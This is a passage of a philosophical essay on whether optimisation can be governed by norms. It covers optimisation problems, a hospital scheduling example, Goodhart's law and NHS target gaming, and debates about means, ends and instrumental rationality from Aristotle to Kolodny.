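# Instrumental and justificatory reasoning: whether optimisation can be governed by norms

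## What optimisation settles and what it leaves open

Instrumental reasoning is reasoning about how to achieve an end. A traveller who wants to be in Leeds by noon reasons instrumentally when working out which train to catch. Justificatory reasoning is reasoning about whether good reasons support the end or the way someone pursues it. The traveller reasons this way when considering whether to go to Leeds at all if a friend in York needs help that morning, or whether one may travel without a ticket. Both belong to practical reason, the capacity people use when they think about what to do. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, distinguish this capacity by its starting question, which is what one ought to do rather than what is going to happen.

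Optimisation means choosing, from the available options, the one that scores highest on a stated measure. It is about the most exact form of instrumental reasoning. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, recount how American and Soviet mathematicians and economists took it up during the Second World War for problems ranging from wood production to the allocation of air forces. Philosophers dispute whether an optimisation result ever answers the justificatory question as well, though it can appear to because it comes with a number and sometimes a proof. They also dispute whether an agent that chooses by a score can be governed by standards that do not come from the score.

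### The parts of an optimisation problem

An optimisation problem has three parts. The options are the things the decision-maker could choose. The objective, or success criterion, is the measure that ranks them. The constraints are limits on which options the decision-maker may choose, whatever those options score. In standard notation the problem is to

$$\text{maximise } f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(x) \leq 0, \quad h_j(x) = 0$$

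where $x$ is an option written as a list of numbers, $f$ gives each option its score, and the conditions on $g_i$ and $h_j$ express the constraints. The solution is the highest-scoring option among those that meet every condition. (Minimising is the same exercise with the sign of $f$ reversed.) A constraint removes an option from the comparison altogether, unlike a penalty, which only lowers its score.

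The word "objective" here means a goal, not "impartial". Carissimo and Korecki point out in *Limits of Optimization* (2023) that an objective may exist only because somebody pursues it, and they treat choosing an objective as a separate problem from searching for the best option.

Decision-makers often do not know which outcome an act will have. The usual method is then to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Each outcome is given a number, its utility, for how good or how preferred it is. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability given the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and walking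 dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

The advice, then, depends on how much better one outcome is than another, and the calculation takes those amounts as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents the theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate.

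### A hospital chooses a schedule

A hospital has one specialist bed and ten patients who need it. Eight need it for one day each and two for six days each. A planner drafts three schedules, and the hospital decides to adopt the one with the shortest average wait, counted in days from the start of the schedule until the patient gets the bed.

| Schedule | Patients treated | Average wait of patients on the schedule | Average wait of the two long-stay patients |
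|---|---|---|---|
| Long stays first | 10 | 13 days | 3 days |
| Short stays first | 10 | 5 days | 11 days |
| Short stays only | 8 | 3.5 days | never treated |

The short-stays-only schedule wins because it leaves out the two patients who are slow to treat. The arithmetic is correct. The result could have been worse if the planner had drafted more than three options, since a program free to search every possible schedule could reach an average wait of zero by treating only one patient. Laufer and colleagues make the same point about carmakers who say that safety comes first, noting that if safety were the only objective, the best car would be one that stayed parked.

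The hospital's winning score leaves several questions open, including whether waiting time, averaged in this way, is the right aim. If the two long-stay patients are also the sickest, the hospital might care most about how long they wait, which would make the schedule that puts them first the best. If it cares about the average over all ten patients and insists on treating them all, putting short stays first is best. Each of the three schedules is optimal by some measure, and recalculating will not show which column of the table ought to matter.

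Another open question is who counts. In the example, the average leaves out two people because the schedule does. Real waiting lists raise a milder version of this problem. *NHS* (Smyth, 2026), a health minister's written answer to the UK Parliament, reports that 21.8 million treatment pathways left the English waiting list in 2025/26. Of these, 18.6 million were completed pathways and 3.18 million were "unreported removals". The Office for Statistics Regulation (2026), which oversees official statistics in the UK, wrote that the published figures do not yet clearly separate treated patients from those who left the list untreated. This is not evidence that hospitals drop people to improve their numbers. One patient can have several pathways, and NHS England's *Unreported Removals Summary* (2026) gives ordinary reasons for many of the removals, such as duplicate entries and transfers between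 providers. But a reader who has only the total cannot tell whether the list shrank through treatment or in some other way.

Using a measure that counts every patient may not be enough either, since optimising it can still result in some patients being treated worse. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) found that the traditional objective in scheduling medical appointments, minimising the cost of the schedule, can produce racial disparities that nobody intended. An objective that took race into account removed the disparity at a similar cost, but somebody first had to look beyond cost and decide that the disparity mattered.

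Suppose the hospital adds a constraint that every referred patient must appear on the schedule. The short-stays-first schedule then has the best score, an average of 5 days. This is a day and a half worse than the best score available without the constraint, so the hospital cannot have adopted the constraint to improve the score.

Finally, someone needed the authority to make these decisions, and it is not obvious that a planner had it. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities*, a case study of a programme for managing hospital waits, distinguishes legitimacy, the moral authority of the people who decide, from fairness, the conditions a process must meet for its results to be morally acceptable. Researchers on health priorities often use Norman Daniels and James Sabin's framework, called accountability for reasonableness. *Priority setting in developing countries health care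 institutions* explains that the framework requires decision-makers to rely on reasons that fair-minded people can agree are relevant, make their decisions and reasons public, and provide a way to challenge and revise them. Some form of regulation must also back up the process. A schedule produced this way could have the same average wait as one that a planner chose alone.

### Six places where values enter

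The hospital's problems also occur elsewhere. Laufer and colleagues find value judgements at every stage of optimisation, from modelling and measurement through computing to use. They identify six problems that users of the method may neglect.

1. **Misspecified values.** A modeller leaves a value out, or puts it in the wrong place. A value written as a constraint has no further influence once an option satisfies it, so the winning option tends to do the bare minimum. A developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats will probably build exactly the required number.
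2. **Badly drawn decisions.** Modellers treat linked decisions as separate, as when a transit authority first settles its carpool lanes and only then its road tolls, though each affects the other. Or they treat a decision that recurs as if it happened once.
3. **Neglect of other agents.** The objective may serve only the people who chose it. A company board without union members may put earnings into dividends where a board with them would have raised pay.
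4. **Mislabelling and mismeasurement.** The quantity in the model is a noisy or biased stand-in for the one that matters.
5. **Faulty solution steps.** Analysts replace a hard problem with an easier one, or settle for an approximate answer, and call the result optimal without stating how far off it could be.
6. **"Optimal" as a justification.** People take the optimality of a decision to show that the decision is ethically right.

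Their example of biased measurement comes from American health care. An algorithm applied to about 200 million people a year scored patients by risk, so that health systems could direct medical resources to those who needed them most. Its designers had trained it to predict future health costs rather than health needs. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so their past costs were a poor guide to how ill they were, and the algorithm systematically recommended too few of them for help. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who uncovered this in 2019, could trace the cause because they had access to the algorithm's objective function as well as its inputs and outputs, which outsiders rarely get. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed the problem, because the designers had chosen the wrong thing to predict.

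Laufer and colleagues offer two arguments against using "optimal" as a justification. First, replacing "maximise" with "minimise" in any optimisation problem gives a second problem, whose optimal solution is the worst possible choice by the standard of the first. Second, any decision is optimal for some problem, given a narrow enough set of options and a suitable objective. Calling a decision optimal therefore rules nothing out on its own. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) raises a similar concern about "provably true", a phrase that can mislead when the mathematics fits its use only loosely. For example, one could give a sound proof that the short-stays-only schedule is optimal.

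These arguments show that optimality alone cannot justify a decision. If the hospital had good reasons for its aim, counted the right people and respected the right limits, a schedule's top score would still be a good reason to adopt it. The arguments also do not establish which objectives are legitimate, which Laufer and colleagues list as an open question.

### Norms, reasons and justification

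A norm is a standard by which one can judge acts, attitudes or ends correct or incorrect. Some norms are not moral, such as "Proportion your beliefs to the evidence", which is a norm for belief. Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that the instruction to take the means one's ends require is also a norm, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep instrumental reasoning but do without norms.

A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act or attitude, and other reasons can outweigh it. The short-stays-only schedule gets eight people into the bed within about a week, which is a reason to adopt it. But two people never get the bed, and most people would think this a much stronger reason to reject the schedule. Justifying an act, an end or a way of pursuing an end means showing that good reasons support it, taking into account opposing reasons and any norms that apply. A high score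 can be part of a justification, provided there is reason to care about what the score measures. Having adopted the measure is not usually thought to be enough.

An external norm is a norm whose authority does not come from raising the score on the success criterion it governs. A rule that staff must prepare the bed within an hour of a patient's leaving is not external if the hospital keeps it only because it shortens waits. A rule against dropping a referred patient, however, lengthens the shortest average wait available from 3.5 days to 5. If that rule binds the hospital, it does so for some other reason, perhaps because of what a hospital owes to people it has accepted as patients. "External" here means external to the criterion, not to the agent, so a doctor can believe in such a norm wholeheartedly.

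Norms also differ from constraints, though a modeller can often represent a norm as a constraint. Having only one bed constrains the hospital, but nobody does wrong by having one bed. A norm can also apply to the hospital even if no modeller has included it.

### Three questions

With these terms in place, one can ask three things about any agent that chooses by a score:

1. Can a success criterion justify itself?
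2. Can one rewrite every norm as part of the objective?
3. Can a norm govern an optimiser, so that the optimiser acts in a certain way because the norm calls for it and does not merely happen to agree with it?

These are easy to confuse, but a norm can fit inside an objective without losing its independence, as the hospital example shows.

Suppose that every norm can be rewritten as a function to maximise. One trivial way to do this, which Kloumann and Tygert (2020) mention in a footnote to *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, is to define a function that equals 1 for whatever actually happens and 0 for everything else. They dismiss this function as useless because nobody can write it down until the choice is over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory states a more substantial result. If a ranking of a finite set of options covers every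 pair and is transitive (if A ranks at least as high as B, and B as C, then A ranks at least as high as C), some utility function represents it, and an agent who follows the ranking counts as maximising that function. So a planner who ranks every schedule that drops a patient below every schedule that keeps them all is maximising something, but so is a planner with the reverse ranking. Since this is true of both planners, it cannot justify either one's criterion. It also doesn't explain why the first planner keeps every patient. The planner may believe that the hospital owes them treatment, or may only fear an inspection.

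It is too easy for a success criterion to justify itself if it only has to give the best results by its own measure. The hospital's current criterion gives the shortest average wait, and maximising the number treated gets the most patients treated, so in a case this simple every criterion passes. Even if some criterion passed a better test, a spreadsheet could rank the schedules by it, and few people would conclude that a norm governs the spreadsheet. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) draws a comparable contrast between a courtroom recording and a witness. Both may yield the same true statement about where the defendant was, but only the witness has an obligation to tell the truth and can keep or break it. It would also remain open whether every other norm, such as honesty with patients about their place in the queue, could be written into the self-justifying criterion.

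Finally, suppose that a norm does govern the first planner. This planner keeps all ten patients because the hospital owes them treatment, would do so without an inspector, and then looks for the shortest average wait among the schedules that include all ten. The planner is then both optimising and governed by a norm. Average waiting time may still be a poor aim, and a theorist may or may not be able to include the planner's refusal to drop patients in some larger objective without losing anything. A sceptic could reply that this planner optimises only part of the time. Sarma would agree, since the paper allows that ordinary agents optimise much of the time and denies only that a norm can govern a system in which maximising determines every step. Whether a norm can govern an optimiser therefore depends largely on whether "optimiser" means an agent that sometimes maximises or one that does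 nothing else.

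## The distinction between means and ends

All three questions assume that one can distinguish an agent's ends from its means. An end is what an agent is trying to achieve or do, and a means is whatever helps to bring an end about. The distinction is easy to draw for the traveller, because being in Leeds by noon is the end and catching the train is a means. It is harder to draw for a pianist, a golfer, or a hospital manager whose job depends on a waiting-time figure.

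### Four ways of serving an end

Philosophers tend to use the word "means" for actions, though in everyday speech a means is often a tool or a resource, such as a hammer or a loan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes four ways an action can serve an end. Flicking a switch causes the room to light up. Playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata. Registering for a conference makes it possible to attend. Getting vaccinated removes a possible obstacle to completing the school year by preventing disease.

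The differences show up when something goes wrong. If the switch fails, a candle can still light the room. A pianist who leaves out the measure cannot make up for it another way, because the performance is then not the whole sonata. Registering does not get anyone to the lecture hall, so a person who registers but stays home has wasted the fee. A vaccination may turn out to have made no difference, if the disease was never going to reach the school. It was still a sensible means, since an action can count as a means even if it has only some chance of helping.

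People also criticise these choices in different ways. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, notes that one can ask whether pursuing something helps to secure a further end, or whether it constitutes pursuing that end. If someone practises scales to play better, whether the scales help is a factual question that a teacher could test. But suppose someone sends an old friend a card every year and regards this as part of being a good friend. A doubter might call it an empty habit, and no study of the effects of greetings cards would settle the matter.

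### Aristotle on deliberation

The best-known statement that practical thinking is about means is in the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle writes that we deliberate "not about ends but about how to achieve ends". A doctor does not deliberate whether to heal, nor an orator whether to persuade, nor a statesman whether to produce good government. They assume the end and work backwards. If there are several ways to reach it, they look for the easiest and best. If there is only one, they ask what it requires, and what that requires in turn, until they arrive at something they can do themselves. If they find that a step is impossible, for example because it requires money they cannot get, they give up. Aristotle compares this process to analysing a geometrical construction, where the last step found in the analysis is the first to be carried out.

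Many translations use "means" for the things Aristotle thinks we deliberate about, but the Greek phrase is wider. Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation About Ends*, explains that it refers more literally to things "toward" or "pertaining to" ends. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, finds two notions in it. The first is a cause, such as a drug that relieves pain or a cloak that keeps out the cold. The second is a constituent, something whose existence already counts as realising the end in part or in full. Aristotle's account of happiness, or flourishing, needs the second notion because he thinks happiness is made up of goods such as health, friendship and virtue. On this account, a good friendship is part of a person's happiness as well as a cause of later happiness.

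Many scholars go further and argue that if things "toward" the end include its parts, then someone who works out which parts make up a happy life is deliberating about the end. On this reading, Aristotle meant only that any one piece of deliberation takes some aim for granted. A doctor treating a patient does not ask whether to heal, but may once have deliberated about whether to become a doctor. Cammack objects that if deciding what counts as the end is deliberation about things toward the end, it is hard to see what "deliberation about the end" could refer to, and the contrast Aristotle draws in several works would be empty. Cammack thinks that Aristotle did mean to deny that we deliberate about ends, but understood deliberation narrowly, as choosing between practical options within one's power. Aristotle does reason about happiness at length, but he describes this with verbs such as "consider",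 "examine" and "define", and not the verb for deliberating.

Both sides agree, then, that ends are open to reason in some form. Whichever side is right, Aristotle's phrase "contributes to" covers more than "causes". A pianist playing a sonata has no vague end to make precise, because the score already fixes what the sonata consists of, yet playing a measure is part of playing the sonata and not a cause of it.

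### Two distinctions in goodness

An end can serve a further end, as when someone earns a degree to get a job. A final end is one that an agent pursues for its own sake and not only for what it brings about. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that the distinction between final ends and means is separate from the distinction between things that have value in themselves and things that get their value from something else. Langton (2007) says that conflating the two got moral philosophy "into a mess".

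The distinction between final and instrumental goods concerns how people value things. They value final goods for their own sakes and instrumental goods for the sake of something else. A separate distinction, between intrinsic and extrinsic goods, concerns where a thing's value comes from. An intrinsic good has its value in itself, while an extrinsic good gets its value from some other source.

Mementos show that the distinction between final and instrumental value is not the same as the one between intrinsic and extrinsic value, as the blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) points out. Suppose a woman keeps her grandmother's broken watch. She does not use it to tell the time and has no plans to sell it. If she learned that a jeweller had swapped it for an identical watch, the one in her drawer would lose most of its value for her. The original has final value for her,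 but this value is extrinsic because it depends on the watch's connection with her grandmother. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) lists several philosophers besides Korsgaard who accept that such values exist. The traditional view was that valuing something for its own sake is the same as valuing it for the properties it has in itself.

A traditionalist might reply that the woman really values the connection, and that the watch is only a means to it. But having the watch is part of being connected; it does not produce the connection the way a drug produces relief. The blog post accommodates what remains of this worry by adding a further distinction, between things someone ultimately cares about and things that contribute value to something larger.

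Korsgaard uses the example of pleasure to show why "extrinsic" should not be equated with "instrumental". Suppose that a country walk is good only because the walker enjoys it. Anyone who equates the two terms has to call the walk a mere means to pleasure. Someone who distinguishes them can say that the walk would not be worth taking without the enjoyment, but that the walker still takes it for its own sake. Korsgaard also compares G. E. Moore with Immanuel Kant. Neither equated the two terms, but they disagreed about whether a thing can be good as an end because people take an interest in it. Moore held that its goodness must be independent of anyone's interest. Korsgaard defends Kant's view that rational choice can make a thing good.

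Calling something a final end only describes how an agent pursues it. A hospital board could come to care about a low average waiting time for its own sake. That would make the low average one of the board's final ends, but it would not make it valuable in itself.

### Activities that are both

Many things are worth doing both for themselves and for their results. A woman might cycle to work because she likes cycling and because it gets her there. We can often find out how much each reason matters by removing the other. If her firm lets her work from home and she still goes out for a ride, she values cycling at least partly for itself. If a sore knee takes away the pleasure but she keeps cycling to work until her bus pass arrives, she also values it as a way of getting there.

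The American pragmatist John Dewey thought that school subjects should be valued both as ends and as means. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education*, he writes that pupils should at some time appreciate arithmetic, as much as poetry, for its own sake. Otherwise, he thinks, it will be less useful to them as a means. If he is right, the two ways of valuing arithmetic help each other, and it would be a mistake to classify it as only a means or only an end.

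These cases are awkward only if every activity must be either a means or an end, but not both. The cyclist's ride is related to two ends, getting to work and the riding itself, and she can say which she has in mind.

### Ends that change on the way

Dewey (1922) also makes a more radical objection in *Human Nature and Conduct*, to the picture of an end as something fixed that lies beyond action and gives it a point. He prefers to speak of "ends-in-view", foreseen consequences that guide what people are doing now. For example, people were already shooting when they set up targets to make their shooting more effective and more interesting. A sailor heads for a port, but the next stretch of activity also begins there. Dewey concludes that an end-in-view is, strictly speaking, "a means in present action", and that means and ends are "two ways of regarding the same actuality".

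The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a walker who comes to a deep ditch on her way to a lake. She wonders whether to jump or build a bridge, and looks around for a log. The only one long enough is narrow at one end, she has poor balance, and a fall would injure her badly. The lake begins to look less attractive. There may also be a hungry bear on the far side. Dewey thinks it would be irrational for her to settle how much she wants to reach the lake before she knows what getting there involves and what will follow.

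This is a fair criticism of much planning, and it applies to how people set up optimisation problems. The umbrella calculation took its three utilities as given, but Dewey doubts that people usually have such numbers ready. His example is a man buying a suit who normally puts durability and low cost ahead of style. This suit, though, is for job interviews, and a good job would change what he can afford and perhaps what he likes. Dewey thinks the man has to decide how much style matters while he looks at the suits. One could reply that he already had a fuller set of preferences, covering suits for interviews, and only discovered it in the shop. It isn't clear what evidence would settle this, since he would buy the same suit either way.

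The usual objection to Dewey is that if every end is open to reassessment in light of its further consequences, and each consequence has to be assessed in turn, the walker will never have a reason to do anything. Dewey answers that at any moment people hold some things dear without appraising them, and that this is enough to guide a decision, though they may appraise the same things at another time. The walker turns back because she does not want to break a leg, and she does not appraise that concern while she is looking at the log.

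That answer seems right, but it leaves more of the ordinary distinction in place than Dewey's slogans suggest. There may be no end that the walker holds fixed in all her thinking, but in this piece of thinking she wants the log in order to get across, not the other way round. The claim that an end-in-view is a means also depends on what counts as the end. The thought of the lake is a means because it helps her to steer, but being at the lake is not.

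### Games

Dewey's shooters set up a target so that they can shoot. Bernard Suits built a theory of games on cases of this kind, which are a problem for the idea that one can always describe an end first and then find the best way to reach it.

Suits (1967), in *What Is a Game?*, raises and then rejects the suggestion that workers look for the most efficient means to their goals while players deliberately choose inefficient ones. Runners go all the way round the track when they could cut across the infield, and anyone who just wanted a ball in a hole would carry it there instead of hitting it with a stick from several hundred yards away. Suits replies that this gets the golfer's end wrong. The golfer wants to get the ball round the course in as few strokes as possible, where a stroke is a swing of a golf club, and a good golfer is as efficient as anyone in pursuing that end. Similarly, a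 poker player who collects a hundred-dollar debt during the evening may leave with more money, but has not won it at poker.

Winning at golf cannot be defined without mentioning the rules, so someone who cheats does not win. Yet the rules are restrictions, so they must keep players from something. *The Elements of Sport* (Suits, 1973) explains this by separating three goals. The pre-lusory goal (from *ludus*, Latin for game) is a state of affairs that can be described without mentioning the game, such as being first across a line or having one's opponent on the floor for a count of ten. The lusory goal is winning, which means reaching that state by permitted means. The third goal is taking part, which Suits counts among the goals people have in life, like wealth or glory. Shooting the other boxer would be a very effective way to reach the pre-lusory goal, but the rules forbid it. Players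 accept the rules just so that the game can take place. Suits therefore summarises playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

A player can reason from means to ends at more than one level. Suits imagines a man in a labyrinth whose friend offers him a lift out in a helicopter. If the man wants to be outside because somebody is waiting for him, he should accept. If he wants to find his own way out, the helicopter is no use to him, although in both cases he is trying to get out of the labyrinth.

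Activities other than games can have ends of this form. In another of Suits's cases, a man with a loaded pistol sees Professor Threat about to murder the sleeping Professor Snooze. The man believes he must never take a life, so he runs to grab Threat's weapon, but he arrives too late and Snooze dies. His end was to save Snooze without killing anyone, just as a golfer's is to sink the ball without touching it by hand. According to Suits, they differ in why they accept the restriction. The golfer accepts it in order to play golf. The rescuer has what Suits calls an external reason, either because killing would damage some other end or because the rule is binding in itself. In the second case, the rule is an external norm in the sense defined earlier. Knowing that an agent has an end of this form is therefore not enough to tell whether the agent is playing a game or obeying a norm.

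### Ends and the measures that track them

Suits remarks that a golfer who lies about the score can take home the trophy without having won. An honest score is an ideal measure of winning, because winning at golf consists in taking the fewest strokes. Few measures are this closely tied to the end they track. A hospital's waiting-time record is evidence of how it treats its patients, but short waits are at best a part of treating them well. One can separate an end from its measure by asking whether the agent would still want a better figure if nothing else improved.

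A measure tends to become a worse guide to its goal when people are under pressure to improve it. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated the law that bears his name while analysing British attempts to control inflation through targets for the money supply. As quoted in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), the law holds that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". This happens because people change what they do when they know that others will use the data to control them. Hospitals that look after patients well may also have short waits, so waiting times can be a reasonable guide to care. Once managers' jobs depend on waiting times, they have a reason to shorten them, or appear to, in ways that have nothing to do with care.

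Bevan and Hood's *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006) examines a large example. From 2001 the government published annual ratings, from zero to three stars, for the trusts that run hospitals, ambulances and other services in the English NHS. The ratings were based on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of them "key", and managers of badly rated trusts risked public shame and dismissal.

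The reported results were impressive. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments, and by April to June 2004 5.3 per cent did. Ambulance trusts were supposed to reach 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some had managed only 40 per cent in 1999–2000, but after the target began to count towards star ratings even the worst reached nearly 70 per cent. At the end of March 2003 almost nobody on an English waiting list for planned admission had waited more than a year. The figures were 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 in Wales and 22 in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

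Inspectors, auditors and others also found that staff had met targets in ways such as these:

| Target | How some organisations met it |
|---|---|
| Reach life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | Staff "corrected" response times to under 8 minutes |
| See and discharge or admit emergency patients within 4 hours | Patients waited in ambulances outside until the department could be sure of seeing them in time; managers brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the measurement was going on |
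| Move emergency admissions from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours | Staff put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds |
| See new eye patients promptly | One hospital cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which had no target |
| Give patients a GP appointment within 48 hours | Practices refused to book anything further ahead |

A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their times. At the eye clinic, 25 patients lost their vision over two years because of the delays, and Bevan and Hood think this is probably an underestimate. According to official figures for 2004/05, 96 per cent of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed reported the same. Some of this large gap may come from patients misremembering how long they were there.

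Some of these responses are worse than others. Extra staff do treat people faster, but only until the measuring stops. Counting a trolley as a bed changes nothing for the patient on it. Staff in the eye clinic improved the figure by neglecting people it didn't count, and the short-stays-only schedule won in the hospital example the same way.

The targets seem to have done some good, although Bevan and Hood say they cannot tell how much of the improvement was genuine because nobody audited the data systematically. In the studies they cite, between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations gamed the figures, which they call a significant minority. They recommend better audits, in-person inspections and less predictable monitoring, rather than an end to targets. An LSE account of Bevan's research quotes Nicholas Timmins's later verdict that there is "no doubt" the approach worked by making waiting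 times a priority, and that waits in England fell "sharply and steadily". This is compatible with Goodhart's law, which describes only a tendency. Patients care about waiting, so a hospital that tries to improve its figures will often help them too.

### Roles in a piece of reasoning

Ministers could treat the four-hour figure as a means of improving emergency care. For a manager under threat of dismissal, hitting the same figure was a goal, and also a means of keeping the job. Aristotle describes a similar arrangement at the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where bridle-making serves horsemanship and horsemanship serves the art of war. The bridle-maker's goal is to produce a bridle, which the rider then uses to do something else.

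"Means" and "end" name roles in a piece of reasoning. The end is what the agent treats as settled for the time being, and the means are what the agent considers for their contribution to it. The same thing can have different roles for different people, or for one person on different days, and the cyclist's ride plays both roles at once. This account keeps the distinction while accepting most of what Dewey says about revising ends. It also fits games, where players can treat a rule as part of the end when trying to win and as a restriction when deciding how easy to make the game.

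Korsgaard's other distinction, between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness, concerns whether something is good in itself, not whether someone is pursuing it as an end. A person can befriend a colleague purely to get a promotion, and if friendship is good in itself, it remains so while this person uses it as a means. There may be a fixed class of things that are good in themselves, but even a complete list of them would not show which, if any, somebody was reasoning towards.

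Taking an end as settled in a piece of reasoning does not help to justify it. Aristotle's doctor takes healing for granted because reasoning has to start somewhere, and this is no evidence that the doctor ought to heal this patient. If the patient has refused treatment, the doctor can stop asking how to heal and ask whether to. The doctor will then take something else as settled, perhaps the patient's right to decide.

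## What having an end requires of an agent

Settling on an end seems to limit what an agent can sensibly do next. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a particular car. She agrees that she cannot buy it without making an offer, but says she has no intention of ever making one. Something has gone wrong, however good or bad the car is. Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong and whether she has any reason to correct it.

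The problem is clearest when the end is terrible. Suppose a madman intends to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button is the one way to do it. He seems to have no reason to press it and overwhelming reason not to. Yet as long as he keeps his end, intending to press the button would make his attitudes fit together. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip call this fit between an agent's attitudes "structural rationality", and they call responding to reasons "substantive rationality". They point out that we can judge fit while knowing almost nothing about someone's situation. A person who intends to go to medical school, believes that this requires taking the entrance exam, and doesn't intend to take it is structurally irrational, even if we have no idea whether medicine would suit them.

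Some philosophers think that all reasons come from the agent's desires, and they may have to accept that the madman has a reason to press the button. They still need to distinguish what fits an agent's ends and beliefs from what she has reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who wants a gin and tonic and doesn't know that the gin bottle contains petrol. Intending to mix the contents with tonic fits her end and her beliefs. But if her reasons depend on what would actually satisfy her desire, she has no reason to drink the mixture.

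### How reasons pass from ends to means

If there is reason to achieve an end, there is usually reason to do what achieving it takes. Philosophers say that the reason "transmits" from the end to the means. Raz's example is a mother, Annabel, who cares only about her career. She has reason to feed her two-year-old, so it would make no sense to say she has no reason to buy food. Feeding the child properly is not one of her ends, so her reason to buy food must come from whatever makes feeding the child worth doing, rather than from her having it as an end.

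It is surprisingly hard to state an exact principle for how reasons pass from ends to means. What passes to the means could be an "ought", a reason as strong as the reason for the end, or merely some reason. It could pass to necessary means, which the end requires, or to sufficient means, which are enough to bring it about. These options give six simple principles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem case for each.

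In one case, there is reason to reform a college's policy, but reform needs unanimous approval and one old don resists every change. Killing him is therefore a necessary means. Many people would deny that this gives anyone even a weak reason to kill him. A defender of transmission can reply that there is such a reason, and that mentioning it sounds odd only because the reasons against murder heavily outweigh it. Or the defender can rely only on the principle about "ought". If reform requires a murder, it is no longer true that one ought to reform the college, so the principle does not imply that one ought to kill the don.

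*Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* (Broome 2005) gives a case where it works less well to reply that the reason exists but is heavily outweighed. You have reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon. You could eat the lunch in front of you, or you could kill yourself, which would also prevent hunger. Even if your reason to stay alive is very slight, nothing counts in favour of killing yourself, so it is hard to believe that there was a reason to do it that stronger reasons outweighed. This doesn't quite settle the case of the don, because there is no other way to reform the college, whereas you can avoid hunger by eating lunch.

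A different problem arises when the means will probably not lead to the end. Suppose an editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. Procrastinate ought to review it, and cannot do so without accepting the commission, but is very unlikely to write the review even after accepting. Professor Dispatch gets the same request and would almost certainly write the review. Dispatch seems to have more reason to accept, and perhaps Procrastinate ought to decline. Benjamin Kiesewetter replies that if Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, and also ought to decline, then it would be impossible to do everything Procrastinate ought to do.

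In *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, White discusses a principle proposed by Niko Kolodny that takes probability into account. If there is reason for an end, there is reason for any act with some chance of helping to bring it about, and the strength of this reason depends on the reason for the end and on the probability that the act will help. On this principle, Procrastinate has a reason to accept, but a weaker one than Dispatch has.

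Appealing to probability does not solve the problem of superfluous means. A doctor is sure to give a patient one drug, which will relieve the patient's pain. A second drug would neutralise the first and then combine with it to form a third, which would also relieve the pain. Giving the second drug would be sufficient for relief and would even help to cause it, but the doctor seems to have no reason to give it. Any drawback to giving it, however small, is enough to decide against it, which suggests that there is no reason in its favour. As worded, Kolodny's principle appears to imply, wrongly, that there is one.

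All of these principles leave out what the agent intends, which White thinks is a mistake. In White's example, someone has a free afternoon and could visit a friend, Gilly, who lives to the north across the river, or see a Van Gogh exhibition at a museum to the south. Both are worthwhile, but there is time for only one. If the person is going to the museum, crossing the river is a waste of time, even though it is a necessary means to something worthwhile. Kolodny could say that intending to visit Gilly matters because it makes it likely that crossing will help. White objects that people could then strengthen their reasons to take the means to the worse of two ends just by choosing that end. White proposes instead that there was never a reason simply to cross the river, only a reason to cross it for the sake of seeing Gilly, which comes from the value of seeing her. If this is right, intentions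 matter to instrumental reasons but are not a source of them.

### When attitudes fit together

The car buyer's problem is one of fit. Instrumental coherence is, roughly, not intending an end while refusing to intend what one believes is a necessary means to it. More exactly, an agent is instrumentally incoherent at a given time if, at that time, she

- intends to achieve an end,
- believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends to take a certain means, and
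- does not intend to take that means.

Each part of the second condition excludes people who are not incoherent. The means must be necessary, because someone who intends to go to Alaska and refuses to fly may be planning to go by sea. Intending the means must also be necessary. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth may believe that it can't come out without pain. She has to intend to use her instruments, but she doesn't have to intend the pain, since it will happen anyway. Finally, the intention must be necessary now. A new doctoral student who knows that she will one day have to submit some final paperwork can leave that decision for later. Raz notes that, with these restrictions, opportunities for this kind of incoherence may be quite rare.

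### Narrow and wide readings

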